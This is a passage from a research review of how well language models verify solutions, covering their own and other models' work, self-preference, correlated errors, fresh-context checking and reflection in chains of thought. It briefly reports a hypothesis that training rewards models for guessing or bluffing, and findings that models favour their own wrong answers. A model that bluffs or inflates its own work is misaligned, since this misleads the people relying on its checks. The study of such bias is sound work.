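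Lu and colleagues also compared Qwen models before and after post-training. Post-training improved problem-solving by an average of 8.2% for Qwen2.5 and 35.4% for Qwen3. As verifiers, the post-trained models rejected fewer correct solutions but accepted more of their own wrong ones, and the gain from self-verification fell. The gain from verifying solutions from other model families rose, especially for Qwen3.

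Part of the fall in self-verification gain would happen without any bias, because filtering helps less when the generator is more accurate. But the generator's higher accuracy can't explain why the false positive rate rose.

### Bias or an earlier check

Lu and colleagues offer two explanations for the small gains from self-verification. One is that a model is biased towards solutions that resemble its own reasoning. The other is that the model has already checked its work. Qwen3 and DeepSeek models used phrases such as "let me check" in most of their solutions, so they may already have removed the errors they could find, leaving little for a second pass by the same model to catch.

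In support of the second explanation, two families used such phrases often and gained little, while the two that rarely used them gained more. This correlation is weak evidence because it covers only four families, which also differed in accuracy.

An experiment could separate the two explanations by removing the earlier check. Qwen3's long reasoning can be turned off, so a researcher could have it solve problems with long reasoning off, then judge the solutions with it on. If the earlier check explains the small gains, the gain from self-verification should rise sharply. If bias explains them, Qwen3 should still accept more of its own wrong solutions than an equally capable model from another family. Both verifiers would have to judge the same solutions, because turning off reasoning probably also makes the errors easier to find.

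The reverse test would have Qwen3 check solutions from another strong model that had also checked its own work. If bias is the main problem, Qwen3 should be good at finding their errors. If the problem is that only difficult errors survive an earlier check, Qwen3 should do about as badly as it does on its own solutions.

### Strong generators make errors that are harder to catch

*Variation in Verification* gives a third possible explanation. Nearly every verifier in the study was worse at detecting errors from strong generators than from weak ones. For example, Qwen2.5 72B rejected 68% of the wrong math solutions from Llama 3.1 8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3 32B.

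The share of wrong solutions a verifier rejects can make a large difference to accuracy. Suppose a generator is right 80% of the time and the verifier accepts all its right solutions. Rejecting 68% of the wrong ones would raise accuracy among accepted solutions to 93%, while rejecting 17% would raise it to only 83%.

The likely reason is that weak models make obvious errors, such as contradicting themselves. Strong models more often make an early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it. Another language model that searched the solutions for surface-level errors found fewer in those from stronger generators.

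Strong generators' errors are harder to find, which complicates the results of Lu and colleagues. In their self-verification setting, a strong model judges only solutions from a strong generator, while its cross-family results are averaged over strong and weak generators. Strong models would therefore do worse at self-verification than at cross-family verification even if they had no bias towards their own work. Post-training creates the same problem because it makes a model a better verifier but also makes its own errors harder to find. A fairer comparison would give the same solutions to verifiers of equal ability from different families.

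Verifiers were less likely to accept correct solutions to harder problems, partly because they tended to solve the problem themselves and compare answers, so they rejected a correct solution when their own answer was wrong. Among hard problems, 39.1% of wrongful rejections contained this kind of mistake. Difficulty had no consistent effect on how often verifiers rejected wrong solutions.

A stronger verifier helped most on problems of medium difficulty. On hard mathematics problems, verifiers' accuracy levelled off at about 65%, with right and wrong solutions given equal weight. GPT-4o was also little better than the much smaller Qwen2.5 7B at checking a strong generator's solutions, because neither could find many of the errors.

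Verification helped weak and medium generators most. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma 2 9B was 10.3 points less accurate than Gemma 2 27B. After GPT-4o filtered both models' solutions, the gap shrank to 2.5 points.

### Difference without strength

A verifier can have no weaknesses in common with the generator and still be useless. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* shows this by adding random errors to a perfect verifier. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) used best-of-32 selection on GSM8K, with solutions from a model of about 1 billion weights:

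| Selection method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 20.9% |
| Majority vote | 45.5% |
| Perfect verifier | 77.2% |
| 10% of verdicts reversed | 53.1% |
| 30% of verdicts reversed | 28.7% |
| 50% of verdicts reversed | 21.1% |

Randomly reversing 30% of the verifier's verdicts made it much worse than a majority vote, even though these errors were unrelated to the generator's weaknesses. When a weak generator produces 32 solutions per problem, a verifier with even a modest error rate accepts many wrong ones.

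In *The Self-Verification Cliff*, Jain tested how well real models choose among their own solutions to 86 AIME problems. Each model wrote eight solutions to every problem and then chose one. GPT-5.4-mini produced at least one right solution for 54.7% of the problems but chose a right one for only 41.9%. Its choices recovered 36% of the headroom, the improvement that perfect selection would have brought. These figures imply a starting accuracy of about 35%. Gemini-3.5-flash recovered 43% of its headroom. Majority voting didn't solve the selection problem, because the wrong answers varied too much for the vote to be reliable.

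A stronger verifier from another family raised accuracy by 3.5 points over self-selection, while a weaker one lowered it by 2.3. These changes are in the expected direction, but they amount to only about three and two problems out of 86 and could easily be chance. Jain also reports that the stronger generator had the larger gap between producing a right solution and choosing it, but two models aren't enough to show a trend. The paper has a single author and is listed on the website of the ICML 2026 machine-learning conference, but the listing doesn't show whether it belongs to the main conference or a workshop.

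*V1*, another ICML paper, reports that models are substantially better at comparing two solutions than at scoring each one separately. Comparing solutions in pairs may therefore let a single model recover some of the headroom that Jain's models missed.

Shu (2026), in *When Verifiers Vote Backwards under Verdict Substitution*, tried to separate difference from strength by swapping the models' roles. In each test, one model answered a problem seven times, and Shu replaced one of the seven votes with a vote from another model. An answer key marked each vote as right or wrong, so this was a way to measure a vote's value, not a usable system. Replacing one vote can change the result only when the original vote was 4–3, so Shu reported the effect on those close cases:

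| Generator | Second model | Their accuracy | Change in close cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 64%, 86% | +24.2 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GPT-4o-mini | 84%, 63% | −11.2 points |
| Doubao-1.5-lite | GPT-5.4 | 68%, 99% | +17.5 points |
| Kimi-K2.7-Code | GPT-4.1-mini | 88%, 87% | −24.5 points |

The first two rows are from hard mathematics problems and the last two from programming. Both mathematics tests used a different model as the partner, but only the stronger partner helped. An extra vote from GPT-4o-mini itself made no difference to its own results. Given the reversed test, it would be premature to conclude from this that a vote has to come from a different model to be useful.

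The Kimi result is based on only 14 close cases, but it suggests that overall accuracy can be misleading too. GPT-4.1-mini was right 87% of the time overall but only 36% in the close cases. It was unreliable on the problems where Kimi's answers most needed checking, like the similar checker in the apple example.

The effects on overall accuracy were much smaller. Only 59 of the 570 votes in the first test were close, so a gain of 24.2 points on those votes raised overall accuracy by about 2.5 points. When Shu used an ordinary vote on final answers, the loss from the weaker model shrank to 0.9 points and was no longer statistically significant.

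A developer with access to a stronger model could also use it to solve the problem. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was 86% accurate by itself, so using it only to replace one of GPT-4o-mini's votes would waste most of its ability. A strong verifier is worth using when checking takes much less compute than solving, or when the two models together do better than the stronger one alone.

### Preference for a model's own answers

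The concern about self-verification is partly based on research into self-preference, a model's tendency to rate its own writing above other writing that people consider equally good. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found this tendency in leading models. When the researchers used prompting and further training to change how well a model recognised its own text, better recognition went with stronger self-preference. This suggests that models may favour their own answers because they recognise them.

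But a strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, tested this on mathematics, factual questions and programming, where they could check the answers. Eleven models compared their own answers with those of seven others. On mathematics problems where exactly one of the two answers was right, Qwen2.5 72B was right about 97% of the time when it preferred its own answer.

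When the model's own answer was wrong and the other answer was right, Qwen2.5 72B still chose its own answer 86% of the time in mathematics and 73% of the time on factual questions. Stronger models were wrong less often, but when wrong they were generally more likely to prefer their own answer. Writing a longer chain of thought before the verdict reduced this preference. For self-verification, the 86% matters more than the 97%, because a verifier's main job is to catch the generator's mistakes.

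Even the 86% doesn't show that a model favours an answer because it wrote it, since a model that answers a question wrongly probably also has trouble judging answers to it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) controlled for this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge prefers the replacement just as often, authorship can't explain the preference.

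They applied this control to four earlier studies, using 16 models and nine datasets. On average, it accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference. In a reading comprehension test, for example, Llama 3.1 8B preferred its own wrong answers 33.5% of the time, but preferred other models' wrong answers even more often.

On open-ended requests, where a panel of other models decided which response was better, the control removed all self-preference in the smallest Qwen2.5 models but not in the larger ones. The 7B model still preferred its own worse responses by an extra 4.9 points, the 14B model by 9.2, and the 32B model by 11.9. Gemma 2 9B did so by 22.9 points.

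Models also share preferences. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which five models chose between descriptions written by people and descriptions written by the same five models. All five favoured model-written text, but each model's extra preference for its own text was only about 2 percentage points and not statistically significant. The experiment tested preferences for descriptions of products, films and research papers, so it is weak evidence about how models judge proofs.

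The shared-errors argument doesn't depend on models recognising their own work. If a model accepts 2 bags as the answer because it misread the apple problem, it will accept that answer from any author. Catching the error requires a verifier that reads the problem correctly, so hiding the author's identity or rewriting the solution in another style won't help. The control by Roytburg and colleagues therefore weakens the claim that models favour their own writing, but it doesn't show that self-verification is safe.

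A more direct test is to have two models judge the same solutions. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) did this in a preregistered experiment (the analysis plan was fixed in advance), in which two models each ranked their own outputs and the other's. Each model ranked its own outputs slightly more accurately than the other model did (0.617 against 0.592, and 0.639 against 0.591). This is the opposite of what the shared-errors argument predicts, but both differences were within the margin of error, and the paper treats the question as unresolved. A baseline that used only output length scored higher, at 0.655 and 0.674, so neither model was a particularly good judge.

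### Errors that different models share

Changing the model helps only if the new model makes different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, using results from two public leaderboards of 71 and 349 models. On the 71-model leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On the 349-model leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%.

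Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often on wrong answers. On the larger leaderboard, a shared company added 6.6 points to this agreement and a shared architecture added 7.6, after accounting for accuracy and other characteristics. This supports choosing a verifier from another family, but the effect is modest compared with how often unrelated models agree.

More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies. Some of this agreement may come from mistakes in the answer key, since accurate models will tend to agree on a right answer that the key marks as wrong. If the rest is real, using a verifier from another company may become less useful as models improve. Models sold by different companies may also be the same model. Models from Google and the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions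 that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

Kim and colleagues tested how shared errors affect judging by using one model's answers as the answer key for others. The judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. It often overstated accuracy more for models from its own company. Verifiers that write out their reasoning could do better, but those that solve the problem and compare answers have the same weakness.

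Models' errors are even more strongly correlated in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. At 0.77, averaging three models reduces random error only about as much as averaging 1.2 independent forecasters would. The correlation may be lower in mathematics, where a verifier can check the working instead of predicting the future.

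### A second reviewer

Two models with partly different weaknesses may be more useful together than when one replaces the other. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested this on code, tutorials and presentation scripts. (A different Song measured the generation-verification gap.) Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces, which contained 150 planted errors. The reviewers were Claude in a new session, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash.

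GPT-5.4 was not significantly better than Claude at reviewing Claude's work, and Gemini 2.5 Flash was no better. But Claude and the outside models found partly different errors. Two Claude reviews had 52% of the errors they found in common, compared with 37–46% for reviews by two different models. Together, one review by Claude and one by another model found 56.7% of the planted errors, while two Claude reviews found 42.7%.

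Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. Some of the benefit may have come from GPT-5.4's ability rather than its difference from Claude. Song excluded one run of same-session reviews because most of its text appeared in the script that had created the files. The remaining Claude records should also be treated with caution because Song couldn't verify them against the original outputs.

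Adding a second model can also make an already accurate system worse. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) compared majority voting with selection by a different model on questions about videos. Using the second model raised accuracy from 79.2% to 87.2% on one benchmark and made no significant difference on another. On a third, where voting was already 91% accurate, it lowered accuracy by 3.3 points. The amount of room for improvement didn't reliably predict which method would be more accurate, so a developer would need to test both on a sample of problems with known answers.

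## Checking by the same model in a separate context

A developer with only one model can still separate the checker from the generator by changing the context. The model writes a solution in one conversation and checks it in another, which contains the problem and the solution but not the rest of the first conversation. Since the weights stay the same, any benefit has to come from the change in context.

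Chat models make this easy to study because special tokens divide their context into turns and label each turn as the user's or the model's. An experimenter can put the same text under either label and compare what the model does next.

### One error in two places

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) compared two placements of the same wrong solution. In one condition, the wrong solution was already in the model's own turn, and the model could continue from there. In the other, the user's turn contained the problem and the wrong solution, and the model wrote a reply. In the apple problem, the three lines ending in "7 bags" would be the same in both conditions.

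Tsui's measure, the self-correction blind spot, compares how often the model reaches the right answer in each condition:

$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{P(\text{right answer} \mid \text{error in the model's turn})}{P(\text{right answer} \mid \text{error in the user's turn})}$$

If a model reaches 8 bags in 80 of 100 trials when the error is in the user's turn and in 20 of 100 when the error is in its own, its blind spot is (80 − 20) / 80 = 0.75. Dividing by the user-turn result discounts errors that the model doesn't know how to fix. If it can fix a mistake in the user's turn, lack of knowledge can't explain why it leaves the same mistake in its own. Tsui sets the value to 0 for a model that never corrects the error in the user's turn.

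The main tests used 14 open models that don't write long reasoning before they answer. They covered 286 trivial questions with wrong answers (such as 1 + 1 = 3), 1,313 GSM8K solutions in which GPT-4.1 had inserted a mistake, and 448 faulty solutions from the step-labelled dataset of Lightman and colleagues. The mistakes in the last set were unintentional errors by a language model, though not the model under test. The table gives the average share of correct final answers.

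| Condition | Trivial questions | Planted errors, GSM8K | Another model's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the model's turn | 49.9% | 18.3% | 20.0% |
| Error in the user's turn | 91.0% | 88.1% | 62.0% |
| Error in the model's turn, followed by "Wait" | 95.7% | 79.6% | 50.4% |
| Error in the model's turn, followed by "But" | 92.2% | 61.1% | 43.0% |

The blind spot averaged 64.5%, but models varied a lot. On the trivial questions, Llama 4 Scout corrected 97.6% of the errors in its own turn, while Qwen3 14B corrected 0.4%. Two commercial models had smaller blind spots than average, 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. On the logic and object-tracking mistakes that Tyen and colleagues had collected, the blind spot averaged 62.8% across four open models.

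Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, without any training or change of label. The models evidently could correct most of these errors but weren't doing so.

But the two conditions differ in the answer's position as well as its apparent author. When the model's turn already contains a finished answer, the most likely next token may be the one that ends the turn. In Tsui's example, a model whose turn reads "The answer is 3" stops there. When the same words are in the user's turn, the model has to write a reply, and a correction is a natural one. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't vary the label and the position independently, and so limits the claim to "conversational role". The large effect of "Wait" is what one would expect if much of the blind spot arose because nothing prompted the model to check.

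### Errors that the models made themselves

The 64.5% figure is based on errors from sources other than the models themselves. Tsui also gave three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters their own earlier wrong answers, placed in the user's turn. They corrected between 4.3% and 10.8% of these answers, depending on the model and the questions.

The blind-spot formula is useless here because Tsui selected errors that the models had left uncorrected. Accuracy in the model's own turn is therefore zero by construction, and the formula gives a blind spot of 1 for any model that fixes even one error in the user's turn.

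Planted errors usually sit in problems that the model can solve, whereas a model's own errors are concentrated in problems it finds hard. Moving a solution to the user's turn led to a right answer for 62–91% of the planted errors in the main tests, but for only 4.3–10.8% of the models' own. The headline 64.5% therefore describes errors that were mostly fixable, and doesn't estimate how often a model would correct itself if a developer moved its answers to a new conversation. Tsui likewise calls the size of the blind spot a property of the controlled design, and treats the 4.3–10.8% as a lower bound on the share of a model's errors that it had the knowledge to catch.

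In the formula for revision, these percentages are values of *c*, the chance of fixing a wrong answer. A model that starts at 60% accuracy would gain between 1.7 and 4.3 percentage points if it never changed a right answer to a wrong one. It would lose the whole gain if it did this to more than 2.9% of its right answers at the lower value of *c*, or 7.2% at the higher one. Tsui's tests contain only wrong answers, so they can't measure how often a model makes right answers wrong.

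These figures could still overstate or understate how well the models can verify solutions. The models may have reached some of the right answers by solving the problem again without recognizing the error, as in Li's experiments with Claude 3 Haiku. But Tsui counted only right final answers, and a verifier just needs to reject wrong solutions, which a model may be able to do much more often than it can correct them. Larger models may also do better than these three.

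### Why models leave their own errors alone

Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. In five datasets used to train ordinary chat models, the median example contained no correction markers (words such as "Wait", "But" and "However"). In two datasets written by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170. Training data made up mostly of polished answers therefore contains few examples of correcting a mistake partway through.

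To test this, Tsui trained Llama 3.1 8B further on 5,306 samples of reasoning that included corrections. The blind spot fell by 76.0%, even though over 98% of the samples weren't mathematical and most of the test problems were. The formula slightly overstates the improvement, because the blind spot also shrinks when accuracy on errors in the user's turn falls. On GSM8K, accuracy on errors in the model's own turn rose from 1.9% to 36.3%, but accuracy on errors in the user's turn fell from 65.2% to 55.6%. The blind spot fell from 97% to 35%. If accuracy on the user's errors hadn't changed, it would have fallen to 44%, which is still a large improvement. Reasoning models, which have had far more training of this kind, showed little or no blind spot.

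Another experiment changed the model's activations, the lists of numbers that represent each token as the model processes it, without changing its weights. Tsui recorded the activations at the last token of each error, once with the error in the model's turn and once with it in the user's, and averaged the differences. Tsui then subtracted this average at one layer while the model processed an error in its own turn, which pushed the activations towards what they would have been if the user had written the error.

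On GSM8K, this steering raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on errors in its own turn from 1.9% to 31.4%, nearly halfway to its 65.2% on errors in the user's turn. Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy rose from 19.0% to 60.8%, compared with 89.5% on errors in the user's turn. A random change of the same size had almost no effect on either model. The difference computed on GSM8K generally helped on the other two sets too, although the strongest setting could overshoot. This is good evidence that the way these two models represent the conversational role affects whether they correct an error. "Wait" hardly moved the activations in this direction, so it must work in some other way.

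Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, propose a mathematical mechanism. They treat an error as a small disturbance to the activations and follow it from one step to the next. If the matrix *J*<sub>*t*</sub> describes how a small change before step *t* alters the activations after it, the effect over *T* steps is the product

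$$F_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T} J_t$$

The spectral radius of this product, ρ, is the size of its largest eigenvalue and determines whether a disturbance grows or fades when the product acts on it repeatedly. Petrova and Vejsiu claim that a blind spot exists exactly when ρ is at least 1. They assume that the matrices are bounded in size, that each step adds a smooth update to the previous activations, and that the largest eigenvalue is unique. Their results on reinforcement learning also assume a limit on the size of each training update.

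The theory doesn't fit the experiment it is meant to explain. In Tsui's tests, the error enters the context as ordinary tokens in both conditions, and nothing in *F*<sub>*T*</sub> represents the label that distinguishes them. Petrova and Vejsiu also derive a threshold that a word such as "Wait" has to exceed in order to trigger a correction:

$$\kappa^* = \frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}$$

When ρ is 1 or more, the threshold is zero or negative, so almost any word would pass. They call the threshold vacuous in that range, which is the only range where their theory predicts a blind spot. Their worked figure for "Wait" uses ρ = 0.95, where there should be no blind spot to remove. Their baseline of 64.5% for four models also matches Tsui's average for 14, yet the separate rates they list for the four (64.2%, 61.5%, 9.8% and 7.4%) average about 36%. For now, the spectral account is a conjecture with little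 evidence to support it.

### Rating code in the old conversation or a new one

Tsui's models could correct an error but were not told to look for one. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) explicitly asked models for a judgement, which is closer to how developers use a verifier. Models wrote patches (proposed code changes) for real software problems from the SWE-bench collection, then rated the patches' correctness on a ten-point scale. Each problem's official tests showed whether the patch worked. The researchers selected problems that a weaker model had failed, so that there would be plenty of plausible mistakes to find.

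One experiment varied where a model rated a patch it had written. The model gave its rating in the same response as the patch, in a later turn of the same conversation, or in a new conversation where the patch appeared in the user's turn.

They compared the ratings using AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than random guessing, and 1 means every working patch scores above every failing one. The measure works with any score, including the probability a model assigns to "True" when asked whether a solution is true or false.

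| Where the model rated its patch | AUROC | Pairs ranked wrongly, per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| New conversation | 0.99 | 1 |
| Later turn of the same conversation | 0.92 | 8 |
| Same response | 0.89 | 11 |

The old context inflated the ratings of failing patches more than those of working patches, which already scored well, so the gap between the two groups narrowed. Inflating the ratings of failing patches is worse for a verifier because it raises the false positive rate.

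When the patches came from a different model, the AUROC stayed at 0.99 even with the patch in the judge's own turn. The format therefore caused the problem only when the model had also written the patch. A developer who tests a self-checking prompt on a fixed set of other models' code would miss this, and might set a pass mark too lenient for the model's own code.

This seems to conflict with Tsui's results, where models ignored errors in their own turn even though other models or an experimenter had written them. The results probably differ because Khullar and colleagues asked for a rating. A request to judge may remove most of the effect of the label, as "Wait" did, and leave a smaller bias towards text that the model really produced. If so, the two studies measured different things, and Khullar's is more relevant to a system with an explicit checking step.

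Khullar and colleagues also found that telling a model in a new conversation that it had written the code, or that another model had, usually changed its average rating by no more than half a point out of ten. A larger reasoning budget didn't consistently reduce the bias either. Both tests used ratings of the code's security, not its correctness, and the reasoning test used only Claude Sonnet 4. Still, the authorship result fits what Roytburg and colleagues found about self-preference. Removing the old conversation is more likely to help than hiding the author's name.

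The size of the benefit is less certain than its direction. The AUROC figures come from one dataset, and the paper is unclear about whether GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4 gave the ratings. AUROC also doesn't show where to set the pass mark. A model that rated every failing patch 8 and every working patch 9 would have a perfect AUROC of 1, but a system that accepted anything above 7 would accept every failing patch.

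Asking for the rating in a new conversation takes more computation than asking for it in a follow-up question, because with a follow-up the server can reuse the computation it has already done on the earlier text.

### Systems that separate writing from checking

Several systems for mathematical proofs use this kind of separation. Proofs have no short final answer to vote on, and translating them into Lean is slow, so these systems use a language model to check each proof for mistakes.

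Huang and Yang built a pipeline in 2025 for that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems. The model writes a solution, then repeatedly checks it in a separate step and revises it. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, cite the pipeline as having raised GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 to gold-medal performance. The same procedure worked with models from three companies, which is encouraging. But it also gives a model more attempts and more computation than answering once, so the results don't show how much the separate check contributed.

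Feng and colleagues describe Aletheia, a similar system from Google DeepMind. Its generator, verifier and reviser all call a Gemini model. They work in ordinary mathematical language until the verifier approves a solution or the attempts run out.

The design began with an observation. When the developers separated a model's final solution from the thinking text that had led to it, and added suitable prompts, the model recognised flaws that it had overlooked while writing. Feng and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. Training may have rewarded the model for guessing or bluffing. Alternatively, a long stretch of thinking may act as misleading support for a wrong solution. If *x* is the problem, *w* the thinking and *y* the solution, the second explanation amounts to

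$$P(\text{"correct"} \mid x, w, y) > P(\text{"correct"} \mid x, y)$$

for many wrong solutions. They offer both explanations as hypotheses. The code experiments suggest that the thinking text isn't the whole story, because Khullar and colleagues still found a bias after removing it from the conversation.

Google DeepMind compared Aletheia with Gemini Deep Think, which explores several lines of thought in parallel. Both used the same underlying model, and human experts graded the proofs. On 30 olympiad-level problems, Aletheia scored 93% without tools, more than Deep Think at any level of computation tested. It returned solutions to 29 of them and scored 96% on those. Aletheia also did better than Deep Think on a set of PhD-level exercises. It returned solutions to fewer than 60% of these, and over 82% of the solutions it returned were correct.

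Aletheia used no tools on the olympiad problems, so new evidence can't explain its lead there, but its checking prompts, reviser or option of giving up could. Differences in computation could also contribute, since Feng and colleagues couldn't fix Aletheia's total precisely, although it did better than Deep Think even when Deep Think used more. The comparison therefore supports the system as a whole. Isolating the effect of the context would require a version of Aletheia whose verifier could read the generator's thinking.

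### Shared context in QED

An, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *QED*, give the most explicit argument for separating proof writing from proof checking. QED is an open-source system that tries to prove research-level theorems without human help. In early experiments, they found that a model that wrote and checked a proof in the same session tended to accept its own argument, mistakes included. They call this context contamination. QED's verifier therefore receives only the problem and the finished proof.

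An and colleagues' earliest version used separate calls to one model for the prover and the verifier. They write that the verifier still missed subtle flaws, despite its fresh context, because it shared the prover's reasoning patterns. They give no figures, but their account matches the Rethlas case, where a GPT-5.4 verifier accepted an incomplete proof by another GPT-5.4 agent.

The later version of QED checks a proof in stages. The verifier first compares the claim with the original problem word by word, since models sometimes prove an easier statement. It then checks that the proof is complete, looks up every cited theorem at its source and examines how the parts of the argument fit together. It reads the proof step by step only if these checks pass. The citation checks use evidence from outside the proof, so the verifier differs from the prover in more than its context.

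Seven experts or expert groups supplied 18 research projects with no known solution, and QED solved five. In the runs for which An and colleagues report the verifier's results, GPT-5.5 both wrote and checked the proofs. The verifier accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs, and the experts agreed that all 17 were correct.

An and colleagues call this a false positive rate of 0 out of 17, but it is the share of accepted proofs that were wrong. The denominator of a false positive rate is the number of wrong proofs, and nobody knows exactly how many of the 214 were wrong. If all 197 rejected proofs were wrong, the rate is 0 out of 197.

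Either way, the sample is too small to rule out errors by the verifier. If 16% of the proofs it accepts were wrong, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing 17 right ones in a row. By the same reasoning, the false positive rate could be as high as about 1.5%, assuming that every rejected proof was wrong. Both calculations treat the proofs as independent. They aren't, because QED solved only five projects, so the accepted proofs must come from a handful of problems, and many of the candidates are revisions of one another.

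Even so, the verifier was clearly useful. Ten single attempts by GPT-5.5 Pro on two of the solved problems produced no complete proof, so correct candidates were probably rare. A verifier that accepted proofs at random would have had almost no chance of choosing 17 correct ones.

An and colleagues don't report how many correct proofs the verifier rejected. All 17 proofs it accepted were correct, but if 17 of the 197 it rejected were also correct, it accepted only half of the correct proofs, and if 51 were, only a quarter. Rejecting a correct proof also costs money, because QED sends the proof back for revision or starts again, and QED's solved cases cost between about $50 and $1,000 each. Aletheia may similarly have found correct solutions to some of the PhD-level exercises and then withheld them.

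These figures also don't show that the separate context was responsible. On two problems, An and colleagues tried removing four other features from QED, including the citation checks and the separate planning stage, and each removal caused a recognisable kind of failure. They didn't report the result of putting the verifier back in the prover's session. A controlled test would have the same model check the same proofs with the same instructions, once in a new conversation and once in the conversation that produced them, and have experts judge every proof. Khullar and colleagues did roughly this for code, where tests could replace the experts.

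For research mathematics, this would take a great deal of expert time, which is why An and colleagues avoided broader tests. Planting known mistakes in correct proofs would take less time, but Tsui's results suggest that it could greatly overstate the benefit, because models are much better at correcting other people's errors than their own.

### Rejecting a solution on any reported error

A model that checks the same solution several times in fresh contexts will write a different check each time, so one check may catch a mistake that another missed. Pessimistic verification rejects a solution if any check reports an error. This suits verifiers whose errors are mostly accepting wrong solutions. A majority vote would help such a verifier little, since most of its checks miss the mistake.

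Suppose a single check accepts a right solution with probability *t* and a wrong one with probability *e*. If the checks are independent, the chance that a solution passes all *k* of them is

$$t_k = t^k, \qquad e_k = e^k$$

For the models that Ahmed and colleagues studied, *t* was about 0.96 and *e* about 0.75. At those rates, a single check would raise a generator's accuracy from 60% to 66%. Five independent checks would raise it to about 84% while accepting 82% of the right solutions.

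Independence is a lot to ask of a model checking with the same weights. Take a verifier with *t* = 0.9 and *e* = 0.5, and 100 solutions of which 40 are wrong. In one case, every wrong solution has a 50% chance of passing each check. In the other, half of the wrong solutions contain a misreading that the verifier shares, and pass 90% of the time, while the other half contain arithmetic slips and pass 10% of the time. A single check accepts 20 wrong solutions in both cases, but further checks have very different effects:

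| Checks | Right solutions accepted | Wrong accepted, independent checks | Precision | Wrong accepted, shared misreading | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54 | 20 | 73% | 20 | 73% |
| 3 | 44 | 5 | 90% | 15 | 75% |
| 5 | 35 | 1 | 97% | 12 | 75% |
| 10 | 21 | 0 | over 99% | 7 | 75% |

With a shared misreading, precision never rises above 75%. Once the extra checks have removed the slips, they reject right solutions and solutions based on the misreading at the same rate. The developer loses more than half of the right solutions and gains almost nothing. Real verifiers probably fall in between. The loss of right solutions may be smaller than in the table, because false alarms tend to fall on the same few solutions, such as those that skip steps a specialist would take for granted.

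Extra checks are most valuable in a system that keeps generating proofs until one passes. If the generator can't solve a problem and the verifier accepts 10% of wrong proofs, ten independent attempts have a 65% chance of getting a wrong proof accepted. Requiring each proof to pass two independent checks reduces that to about 10%. Two checks are more likely to be independent if they test for different things, as QED's stages do. A verifier that has missed a misquoted theorem several times may still detect it when its only task is to compare the quotation with the source.

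## Checking inside a single chain of thought

A model can also check its work within a single turn, by re-reading its chain of thought partway through and sometimes going back to an earlier step. This arrangement separates checking from solving the least. Phrases such as "let me check" in the chains of thought of reasoning models suggest that it is common.

### How training on final answers produces reflection

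Models can learn this habit without being rewarded for checking. In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) used DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reinforcement learning recipe to train a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion weights on CountDown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model earned one reward for a correct final answer and another for putting its reasoning between the required markers. After training, it listed successive attempts and labelled each, for example as "(not 28)" or "(this works)".

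The apple problem shows why this happens. Suppose a model writes "60 − 12 = 42" and, in a few attempts, then writes "Wait, that should be 48". Those attempts end in 8 bags and earn the reward, so training makes their whole text more probable, including the "Wait". But an attempt that reaches 8 bags immediately and then confirms it four times earns the same reward. Training on final answers can encourage empty checks along with useful ones, so how often a model checks its work is a poor guide to how useful those checks are.

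Imitation spreads the habit further. The R1-Distill models, for example, learned to reason from text that DeepSeek-R1 had written.

### What changes after the first answer

*First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) measures the value of these passages. It defines reflection as everything a model writes after its first candidate answer. If a model writes "48 ÷ 6 = 8, so 8 bags. Wait, let me double-check", reflection starts at "Wait". Each stretch between one candidate answer and the next counts as one reflection. It is confirmatory if the answer stays the same, and corrective if a wrong answer becomes right.

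Kang and colleagues collected 3,427 solutions from each of eight reasoning models on five mathematics benchmarks, and used a language model to find the candidate answers in them. Over 90% of reflections were confirmatory, and for most models under 2% were corrective. Averaged over the five benchmarks, accuracy rose by 1.4 to 3.5 points between the first answer and the last. They report that reflections used 16.8% to 47.8% of all tokens, but the averages they list imply about 15% to 41%, as shown in the last column below.

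| Model | First answer right | Final answer right | Net share of errors removed | Tokens spent on reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-7B-RL | 78.8% | 81.2% | 11% | 20% |
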